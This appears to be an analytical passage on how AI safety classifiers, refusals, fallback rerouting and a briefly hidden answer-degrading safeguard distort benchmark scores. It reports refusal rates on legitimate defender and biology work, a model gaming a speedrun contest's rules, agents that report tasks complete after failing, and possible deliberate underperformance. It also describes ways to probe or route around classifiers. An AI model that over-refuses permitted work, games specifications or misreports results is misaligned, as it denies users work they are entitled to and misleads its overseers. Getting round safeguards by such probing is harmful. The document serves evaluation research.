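A similar argument had broken out three years earlier. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%.

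GPT-4 also answered some kinds of questions less often. It gave direct answers to 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. On an opinion survey, its response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that changed behavior is not lost capability, and that everything in the paper was consistent with a change in behavior. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which developers don't repeat because it is so expensive. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can bring out or suppress those capabilities. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether the model was getting better or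 worse in general.

The results on prime numbers were harder to interpret. The original test used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 non-primes and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that neither version could tell primes from non-primes. A later version of Chen and colleagues' paper used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The disagreement may come from the choice of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half of their non-primes would have been even and easy to spot.

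The June version also skipped the step-by-step reasoning the prompt asked for, which had raised the March version's accuracy from 60% to 84%. It might have done just as well if it had reasoned step by step, but the experiment couldn't show this. The July 2026 case is easier to diagnose because a separate filter did the blocking and each reroute leaves a record.

### How often models refuse to help defenders

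False alarms in security work were common well before Fable 5. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from an authorized defender. The paper tested three models from 2024 and found refusals in 12.2% of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama 3.3 (6.6%).

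The refusal rate varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% of those for malware analysis, 22.7% of those for vulnerability assessment, and none of those for log analysis.

Requests that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5% against 11.2%). But the three rates together imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such a word, and that these produced about 13% of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues also found that the words predicted refusals poorly, while a measure of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. A team that only avoided the word "exploit" would therefore still meet most of the refusals.

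Telling the model that the work was authorized didn't help. Requests with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in a security exercise) had a refusal rate of 21.8%, against 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed those phrases and kept the technical content, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often falsely claim to have it.

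The 12.2% figure has some problems because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and counted soft refusals and vague advice along with outright refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for general readers, wrongly describes all 12.2% as outright refusals and says that vague answers would add to the total.

The researchers also checked 200 responses by hand. The automatic method had flagged 50% of these as refusals, while the human reviewers counted 35%, so the paper calls its rates upper bounds. But the method flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so flagged responses must have been overrepresented in the sample.

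The method's labels matched the reviewers' on 80% of the 200 responses, with 35 false alarms among the 100 flagged responses and 5 missed refusals among the other 100. If those error rates hold for the full set, it contains about 100 false alarms and about 100 missed refusals, which roughly cancel out. The overall rate of 12% may therefore be about right, but the rates for individual tasks are less certain.

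These percentages measure trained refusals in older models, so they can't be applied to Fable 5's classifiers. The ranking of tasks may not carry over either, so a team has to test the product it intends to use. The older models refused no log analysis tasks in the competition, but the July classifier did the most harm to results on Mercor's observability tasks, which involve reading logs.

### Planning around a block

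Suppose a team tries Fable 5 on 20 bug reports in early July. The filter reroutes most of them, the results are disappointing, and someone writes "cannot do security work" in the team's notes. Colleagues who read that note later will probably take it as a fact about the model.

The team might then choose the wrong model. Judging by Mercor's figures, if it moved all its programming to Opus 4.8, it would probably lose about 12 points on integration, which the filter hardly affected, and about 6 points on observability, where Fable 5 did better even with the filter. The switch might still make sense because Opus 4.8 is cheaper, but the team should make that decision on price.

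It might also build workarounds, such as rewriting every prompt, splitting a repair into harmless-looking pieces, or sending anything related to security to a second company's model. Some workarounds could backfire. Stating that the work is authorized, an obvious one to try, was associated with more refusals in the competition data. Workarounds also cost money to maintain, and they keep running after they are no longer needed.

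Such a belief can quickly become outdated. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains that the company rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The announcement describes no changes to Fable 5 itself.

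If 90% of a clinic's questions had gone to the fallback model in July, an 85% reduction would leave about 14%. A note from July that Fable 5 "cannot interpret lab results" would have been wrong by the second week of August. But the 85% is an average, and Anthropic says requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, so a drug-discovery team would have seen much less improvement than the clinic. For that team, the useful next step is to apply for one of Anthropic's access programs, since waiting for a more capable model wouldn't remove the block.

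Anthropic changed its cybersecurity filter in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, partly because the new rules let users look for vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits. The next day, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) wrote in *Agents on Rails* that "it does security work now". This example is less clear than the August update because the model and the filter changed together, so some of the improvement could have come from the model.

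Filters also affect what customers buy. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Some of them may have been right to, but customers who leave because of a filter should check again when the filter changes, rather than wait for a new model as they would have to if the model lacked the ability they needed.

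Developers can only retest after a change if they hear about it. In the GPT-4 dispute, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) complained about the lack of release notes and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways. Anthropic announced both the July and the August changes, so a team could have retested after each announcement. Colleagues would also have known what to retest if the team had kept a note such as "the cyber filter rerouted 15 of 20 bug reports on July 3".

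### When to plan on deployed performance

For many decisions, what the product does today matters more than what the model could do without the filter, and this is clearest in urgent work. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and the switch delayed its response. Knowing that the first model had the ability would not have helped during the attack.

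Bianco recommends that security teams track refusal rates and either keep a backup model ready or use a model that won't refuse. The backup seems better for most teams, because they can still use the stronger model for everything it accepts. They should test the backup on real incidents to find its weaknesses before they need it in an emergency.

Deployed performance is also the right basis for judging an agent that works unattended. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete, leaving a system exposed. If a filter blocks one of ten necessary steps, the agent can't finish the job, however capable the model is at the other nine.

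Some blocks are also likely to last. Anthropic intends its classifiers to stop all requests for ransomware, and expects to block penetration testing and exploit development until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. A company that sells penetration tests shouldn't count on using the public version of Fable 5 for that work soon. But Anthropic describes blocks on ordinary debugging as mistakes and has said it is trying to reduce them. A company could reasonably work around those for a month, but it would be risky to sign a three-year contract that assumes they will remain.

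## Refusals partway through biology tasks: Fable 5.1 in September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Even after the August update, Anthropic had described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. On the day of the release, LatchBio, a company that tests AI agents on biological data analysis, published results from 10,552 attempts across its benchmarks. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP, which covers preclinical pharmacology, the stage of drug development before trials in people. It refused every long-horizon task and nearly every task on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks.

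With 93 of 100 tasks blocked on TxBench-PP, the model's underlying ability could fall anywhere in a range 93 points wide. Developers have other ways to test sensitive abilities, including those related to weapons, but an outside laboratory with access only to the public model learns almost nothing about ability from the seven remaining answers.

### Which tasks Fable 5.1 refused

LatchBio calls every stop a refusal, whether a classifier or the model caused it. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about pathogens, as Anthropic intended. It also refused some less obviously risky tasks, such as interpreting disease-related changes in gene copy number or assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug.

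Fable 5.1 rarely refused to write analysis code or choose a statistical test. It never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it accepted genomic tasks that needed no interpretation, such as counting the differences between a sample and a reference sequence. A mouse dataset and a human one can require the same statistics, so the safeguards seem to have responded more to the subject than to the kind of analysis.

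Earlier results from other models fit this pattern. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard in the attached data. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), and the researchers concluded that the wording of a request triggered most refusals.

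### Why the answered tasks can't stand for the rest

Refusals depended on each task's subject, so the tasks that Fable 5.1 answered are not a random sample and may be easier or harder than the others. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Small-Molecule Preclinical Pharmacology* reports that accuracy on TxBench-PP in June ranged from 27% on tasks about screening and prioritizing compounds to 55% on tasks about drug response. An average model that answered seven tasks would get about two right (29%) if all seven came from the first group and about four right (57%) if they all came from the second.

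The long-horizon tasks that the model refused were probably among the hardest. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that the best systems passed only 8 of 72 runs on such tasks. Refusing all of them therefore removes mostly likely failures, which raises a model's score when only the remaining tasks are counted.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test has ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. Without filtering, Model A would solve nine easy tasks and three hard ones, and Model B would solve eight and two. A filter applies only to Model A.

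| Tasks blocked for A | A's score on the tasks it answered | B's score on all 20 tasks | B's score on the tasks A answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| The ten hard tasks | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| The ten easy tasks | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Dropping the blocked tasks changes A's score from 60% to either 90% or 30%. Compared with B's score on the whole test, A then seems to lead by 40 points or trail by 20. On the tasks both models answered, A leads by its true margin of 10 points in either case. Real results will rarely be this neat, since a model can be better at some subjects than others. A comparison on shared tasks also still leaves out whatever the filter removed.

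LatchBio has also shown how much the choice of tasks can affect scores, even without refusals. It asked biologists to solve the 159 tasks in SpatialBench, a test of analyzing where genes are active within a tissue, and kept the 115 that at least one of them could solve. *Human Verification of SpatialBench* reports that models' scores rose by 11.6 points on average, while their order stayed the same. LatchBio removed the same 44 tasks for every model, whereas refusals remove different tasks for different models, which can change their order.

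*BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tested 22 combinations of model and harness on 111 questions about interpreting biological experiments, and the top-ranked combination changed with how refusals were scored. With refusals left out, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code came first with 50.3%. With refusals counted as failures, it dropped to 42.3%, and Grok 4.6 in its developer's own harness came first with 44.1%. Opus 5 refused 17% of its attempts, while Grok refused 0.6%.

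Wang and colleagues caution that refusals distort scores in different directions and by different amounts, so no standard correction will fix them. Judging by their figures, though, Opus 5 is probably more able than Grok at this work, unless the tasks it refused were much harder for it. Even if Grok had solved every attempt it refused, Opus 5 would have matched it by solving about one in seven of its own refused attempts, and it solved half of the attempts it didn't refuse.

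### The comparison with Opus 5

LatchBio said a quantitative comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 was "quite difficult" because few tasks remained and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty. Instead, it described how the models handled particular tasks differently.

In one task, several tools gave different counts of the deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only deletions that at least two tools had found, while Opus 5 counted every deletion that any tool had found and got far too many. In another, some samples came from the same subjects at different times. Fable 5.1 allowed for this, but Opus 5 treated the samples as independent and got the answer wrong. In a third, laboratory plates looked misleadingly similar, partly because the same compounds were in the same positions. Both models noticed the problem, but only Fable 5.1 removed the affected pairs, which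 cut the estimated effect to about a third of its original size.

These examples are good evidence that Fable 5.1 can do careful statistical work, because one clear success is enough to show that. It is hard to judge from them how often the model does so, or how much better it is than Opus 5, because LatchBio was looking for improvements and gave no examples of tasks that Opus 5 handled better.

Anthropic was able to make the quantitative comparison by testing Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the same model. On the 115 verified SpatialBench tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 77.6% and Opus 5 scored 72.5%. On SingleCellBench, another LatchBio test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.9% and Opus 5 scored 60.6%. Opus 5 did better on the hardest part of BioMysteryBench, which asks models to solve puzzles from raw biological data. It scored 51.8% there, and Mythos 5.1 scored 44.1%. The newer model is therefore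 probably somewhat better than Opus 5 at the kind of analysis LatchBio described, but not at every kind of computational biology.

### Blocks in the middle of a task

On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost instantly, which LatchBio took as a sign that the input classifier was responsible. On its other benchmarks, most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had started work. In the median case, the model had produced about 1,900 output tokens and 500 thinking tokens and run four commands before it was blocked.

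An agent's harness returns the result of each command to the model as new input, so the safeguards can respond to data that wasn't in the original request. LatchBio found that the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for gene-activity data, in 40% of the runs blocked midway. The contents of those files may have triggered some of the blocks. To test that, LatchBio would need to know how often the model had opened such files by the same stage in runs that were not blocked. If that share were also about 40%, the files would be a less likely cause.

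Longer tasks also give the safeguards more chances to block the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design job ends the whole job. If each step had an independent 5% chance of being blocked, 77% of five-step tasks would finish, but only 8% of fifty-step tasks would. Real steps are not independent or equally risky, but the greater chance of a block in longer tasks may partly explain why Fable 5.1 completed none of the long-horizon tasks.

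A transcript that stops after four commands still contains some evidence about ability. It shows that the model attempted the task, and an expert can check whether the model opened the right data and chose a sensible method. If the model had already made a serious mistake, the run might well have failed even if it had continued.

A good start is weak evidence that the model would have succeeded. When LatchBio reviewed 1,834 failed attempts on TxBench-PP in June, it found that in most of them the model inspected the data and ran plausible analyses but reached the wrong conclusion. Many of those attempts would probably have looked fine after four commands. An evaluator should therefore count a run blocked midway as blocked, without giving credit for a promising start or treating the missing answer as a failure of ability.

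Blocking attempts partway through could also bias the results within a single task. Suppose a model makes three attempts, and in two of them it examines the data closely enough to trigger a classifier. Only the third attempt, which skips that step and guesses, produces an answer to grade, so the score reflects the model's least careful work. LatchBio didn't report whether this happened, but it could check by comparing blocked and finished attempts at the same task.

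The cause of a block can also be hard to identify. Wang and colleagues attribute every Anthropic refusal in their test to the company's filters rather than the model. Wintermute and colleagues, whose study also involved LatchBio, identify Anthropic's filter blocks by the "refusal" stop reason, which may include the model's own refusals.

Wang and colleagues note that xAI's safeguards can block a single tool call and let the model carry on. They record such a block but don't count the run as a refusal, because it still produces an answer to grade. If losing that tool call led the model to a wrong answer, the score would show an ordinary failure.

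LatchBio recommends that users turn on a fallback model so that a late block doesn't waste the work already done. In an evaluation, however, the resulting score can include the fallback model's work. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback on Toolathlon, a test of everyday office and data tasks. Of 324 attempts, 11 hit a refusal and Opus 4.8 completed some or all of the work. Safeguards ended another 4, which Anthropic counted as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, against 80.6% for Opus 5 without classifiers. Those 15 attempts are 4.6% of the total, so they could account for the whole gap if enough of them failed because of the interruption.

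### The same model in two harnesses

Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi, another harness for AI agents, than in Claude Code on every benchmark LatchBio ran. The largest gap was on the verified SpatialBench tasks, where it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5, however, refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity. An evaluator therefore can't correct for Pi by subtracting a fixed amount from the results.

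LatchBio doesn't explain the 32.5-point gap between harnesses. A harness sets the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), describes the available tools, and controls how much of each file the model sees. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. The Anthropic models were older than Fable 5.1 and answered single questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the system prompt may not account for the gap, and that the tools or the data each harness returns to the model may matter more.

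Anthropic's score of 77.6% for Mythos 5.1 on the verified SpatialBench tasks allows a rough estimate of how much refusals could lower published results. The estimate assumes that Fable 5.1 would match that score in either harness without safeguards, and that the blocked tasks are of average difficulty. A laboratory that counted refusals as failures would then report about 39% with Pi or about 65% with Claude Code. Someone who compared either figure with Anthropic's 72.5% for Opus 5 would wrongly conclude that Fable 5.1 was the weaker model.

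Excluding refusals can widen the score gap between harnesses. In one category of BioSecBench-Function, Opus 4.8 scored 100% in Pi and 58% in Claude Code when Wang and colleagues excluded refusals, but 38% and 36% when they counted refusals as failures. The category had 13 questions with three attempts at each, so Opus 4.8 gave about 15 correct answers in Pi and 14 in Claude Code. It scored 100% in Pi because it refused the questions there that it tried and got wrong in Claude Code.

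*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the harness can also affect how well a model does when nothing blocks it. Laboratories score refusals differently too. Vals AI gives them zero on a biology benchmark, while Wang and colleagues leave them out of their main score. A gap between two laboratories' results could come from any of these choices.

Fable 5.1 had more refusals in Pi, while Opus 5 had more in Claude Code. Running both models in the same harness, which would normally make a comparison fairer, would therefore only partly solve the problem, since a laboratory could make either model look worse by choosing the harness. A better comparison would run both models in both harnesses and, within each harness, compare them only on the tasks that both answered.

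## Restrictions that users could not see: AI-development requests in June 2026

Most of the blocks described so far leave some trace, even if only a log event or an empty reply. At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that left no trace. When a request concerned building frontier language models, the model still answered, but Anthropic made the answer less effective without telling the user.

According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's launch post listed only three areas covered by classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In the post, Anthropic also promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead. The fourth restriction appeared only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. An evaluator who had read the launch post and found no fallback events in the logs would reasonably have concluded that nothing had interfered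 with the run.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of that section, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The original gave pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning chips as examples of restricted work. It named three kinds of method: prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives; steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's behavior by training a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, but gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

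### Why a degraded answer is so hard to score

An evaluator who receives a degraded answer sees a complete reply from the right model, with no refusal text, error code or fallback event. If the reply is wrong, it looks like a weak model's best effort. Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying doesn't detect the degradation, because a degraded answer still changes when the question changes. An evaluator using the test would therefore treat the answer as a real attempt and, if it is wrong, as evidence against the model's ability.

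The formulas for blocked tasks don't help either, because they require B, the number of tasks that the policy layer affected, which is unknown here. If a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, the safeguard may have caused none, some or all of the 55 failures, so the model's underlying ability could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. The evaluator also can't remove the affected tasks and score the rest.

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is reassuring for most tests, since a benchmark of 1,000 questions resembling ordinary traffic would contain 0.3 affected questions on average. But the affected traffic was concentrated. If it all came from 0.1% of organizations, and they sent an average amount of traffic each, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average. A laboratory testing whether Fable 5 could help build language models would send such requests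 on purpose, so the affected share of its requests could be much higher than either figure.

Users also can't reliably tell from the quality of an answer whether something has interfered with it. After the safeguard became visible, a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being notified.

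Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. It treated these as a possible welfare problem because the model appeared distressed, and it found no increase in distress with the version it launched. Failures from a badly tuned safeguard could have been easier to notice, but a grader who didn't know their cause would probably still have concluded that the model reasoned badly.

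Hidden degradation also makes a developer's own scores harder to challenge. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that if an outside laboratory got a lower score than Anthropic had published, Anthropic could attribute the difference to the safeguard, and the laboratory would have no way to check.

### The argument over visible and invisible safeguards

The system card drew strong criticism within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes open-model researcher Nathan Lambert calling the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, which would increase its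 power over them.

Other critics feared that the restriction would keep academics from benchmarking the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author had spoken to could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. The post also argues that Anthropic would lose feedback that had helped it improve earlier classifiers, because users can't report false positives they can't see, and that the safeguard could grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing.

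Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a written ban would least affect the companies most willing to break it. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic later said the restriction targeted data pipelines for frontier-scale models and software for certain non-standard chips, and that the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to train competing models.

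Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. If users can see when a safeguard triggers, they can try different wordings until one gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and interfere with very little harmless work.

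This argument is serious because some automated attacks depend on that kind of feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the example of a UK AISI method that repeatedly revises a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. A slightly worse answer gives such a method much less information than an explicit block.

However, a safeguard hidden from attackers is also hidden from evaluators. Suppose a test has 300 tasks on training models, and a hidden safeguard spoils three answers that would otherwise have been correct. The model solves 178, so it scores 59.3% instead of 60.3%. A visible safeguard has to be broader, and blocks 60 of the tasks. The model solves 144 of the other 240. The visible safeguard is worse for users, but the evaluator can place the model's ability between 48% and 68%. With the hidden one, the evaluator can't rule out any score between 59.3% and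 100%, even though the safeguard lowered the score by only one point.

The probing argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic used visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, if hidden ones are harder to get around. The post raises this question in a footnote. Anthropic's explanation suggests that the choice to hide the AI-development safeguard had a lot to do with the launch date, because the company hadn't had time to make a visible one robust enough. Lambert responds in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that a company shouldn't release a model if it can't meet its safety targets.

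Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the launch. It apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. It also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Users soon complained about false positives. A commenter on Lambert's post had a question flagged that asked why a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had received so little follow-up, though this had little to do with designing a pretraining pipeline.

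The change did not satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch, objected to the restriction on competitive grounds even with a notice. Lambert also disliked the restriction, but he could now test Fable 5 in his own work and know when it was being applied. That knowledge is most of what matters for measurement, because evaluators can count visible blocks even when the filter is overcautious.

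### What Anthropic changed in the system card

The amended card, dated June 11, mentions the earlier safeguard in its changelog. The main text of section 1.5 now describes only the replacement.

| Section 1.5 | Original card, June 9 | Amended card, June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers less effectively | Opus 4.8 answers, or the API returns a refusal |
| What the user learns | Nothing | The apps show which model answered; the API gives a category |
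| Methods | Prompt modification, steering vectors, parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Classifiers that trigger a block or fallback |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations | No figure, but the "vast majority" of AI work should be unaffected |
| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training, chip design | The same |

Anthropic also removed a footnote about how the first version affected the model's alignment. The clearest remaining description is in the chapter on model welfare, which says the initial safeguard involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Someone who reads only section 1.5 of the current card would not learn which methods Anthropic had used or how much traffic it had expected to affect. This matters for anyone using results from the launch period, because the safeguards in place for a test on June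 9 may have been different when the same test was repeated a week later.

The changelog lists no new benchmark scores with the new safeguard. This probably makes no difference for most tests. On SWE-bench Pro, for instance, Fable 5 nearly matched Mythos 5. FrontierSWE is harder to judge because its 17 very long engineering tasks include some machine-learning research, such as designing new training methods. Fable 5 came first, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gives no FrontierSWE score for Mythos 5, so readers can't tell whether the safeguard lowered Fable 5's result or applied to those tasks at all.

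### Milder forms at OpenAI

OpenAI had already changed which model answered some requests without telling the user each time. In early 2026, according to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex, automated monitors could reroute requests flagged as suspected cyber misuse from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. The policy was public, but OpenAI was still working on notices inside the product. A tester could therefore have recorded some of GPT-5.2's answers as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

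Rerouting requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 is a smaller problem for an evaluator than Fable 5's hidden safeguard. GPT-5.2 was answering as well as it could, and a tester could run it separately on the same tasks. If it scored 45% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 60% without rerouting, a run that mixed them would probably score between the two. Nobody outside Anthropic could run the degraded version of Fable 5 separately, so testers had no comparable lower limit.

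OpenAI's "safe completion" training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, changes the model's own answers. Earlier refusal training had mostly taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or decline. Safe-completion training instead rewards answers for being as helpful as the safety rules allow. If a question has both harmless and harmful uses, the model may explain the general principles and leave out the practical details.

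That is often better for the user than a flat refusal, but it produces soft refusals, which score as poor answers under a marking scheme. OpenAI trains GPT-5 to explain its refusals and offer safe alternatives, so a careful human reader can sometimes tell from the wording that the model left something out.

### What an outside tester can infer

If a model does badly in one subject, a tester can check whether it does equally badly on similar work in another. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* allows such a comparison by describing a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible. Fable cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on it. Fable also gamed the rules, so people had to regrade much of its work. If Fable did worse than Opus 4.8 at training language models, a general weakness in machine learning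 would be an unlikely explanation.

A stronger test would use matched tasks. Suppose a tester writes 100 tasks about spreading a weather simulation across many computers, and 100 that require nearly the same engineering for training a language model. Fable 5 solves 70% of the first set and 40% of the second, while Opus 4.8 solves 50% and 48%. Fable 5's score falls by 28 points more than Opus 4.8's, so the drop can't be explained by the second set being equally harder for both models. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 10 points. Chance is unlikely to produce a 28-point difference but could easily produce a 10-point one, so the test might miss a mild restriction.

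A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggested another approach, to show how an attacker could get around the safeguard. The attacker would send hundreds of requests that were almost certain to trigger it, learn what degraded work looked like, and then compare other answers with that baseline. An evaluator could do the same. Another commenter replied that this would be much harder if the model produced its best work only occasionally even without the safeguard, because the tester would need many more attempts to notice that it had stopped.

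The switch to visible fallback also briefly gave testers a way to look for earlier interference. A tester who had run a set of tasks on launch day could have rerun it after the switch and seen which tasks Anthropic's classifiers flagged. If Fable 5's unexpected launch-day failures had been mostly on those tasks, that would have been good evidence of interference, though not conclusive, because the new classifiers covered more requests than the old safeguard did and might also have flagged the hardest tasks.

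These methods can show that a model does unusually badly in one subject, but they can't establish why. The cause could be a hidden safeguard, a gap in the training data, trained caution about the subject, or deliberate underperformance by the model. Finding out would require running the same tasks on the same weights with the safeguard on and off, and checking the logs to see when it triggered. Anthropic could do both. An outside laboratory with access to Mythos 5 could try the comparison, but it would need Anthropic to confirm which safeguards were active in each run.

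## One model with and without safeguards: hacking tests and capability forecasts

Anthropic came close to running that experiment for hacking. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights, so a large difference between them on the same tasks must come from the safeguards. The cybersecurity chapter of their system card reports the results. A forecaster who tested only the public version would have badly misjudged the model's hacking ability.

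ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Each of its 41 environments contains a recent flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to Anthropic, the test divides the work into 16 graded steps, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Software checks each step mechanically, and a model that completes only some of the steps earns partial credit.

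Anthropic ran Mythos 5 with every safeguard off, five times per environment, with a limit of 300 turns. In one set of runs, the model could stop at any point, and it completed 10.44 steps on average. In the other, the harness prompted it to continue if it stopped early, and the average rose to 10.75. The small difference suggests that stopping early lowered the first average only slightly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 steps. The table compares Mythos 5 with two other Claude models, all without safeguards, on ExploitBench and three more hacking tests. The other two are Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners, and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest generally available model before Fable 5.

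| Test | What the figure measures | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Average steps completed, out of 16 | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets on which the model got beyond a simple crash | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

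Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, after 27 turns on average. Mythos 5 also made 410 runs (five attempts with encouragement and five without in each of 41 environments), so Anthropic may have applied Fable 5's classifiers to those same runs. If it did, each run shows both how far the model could get without safeguards and where the safeguards would have intervened.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because Opus 4.8 takes over the flagged requests, so it gives no separate hacking scores for Fable 5. This is a reasonable deduction, but the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower than 5.56. Fable 5, the stronger model, would do about the first 27 turns, which might help. But Anthropic also turned off Opus 4.8's safeguards, and it recommends its Cyber Verification Program to people who want Opus 4.8 for security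 work with both offensive and defensive uses. A user without that access might score lower.

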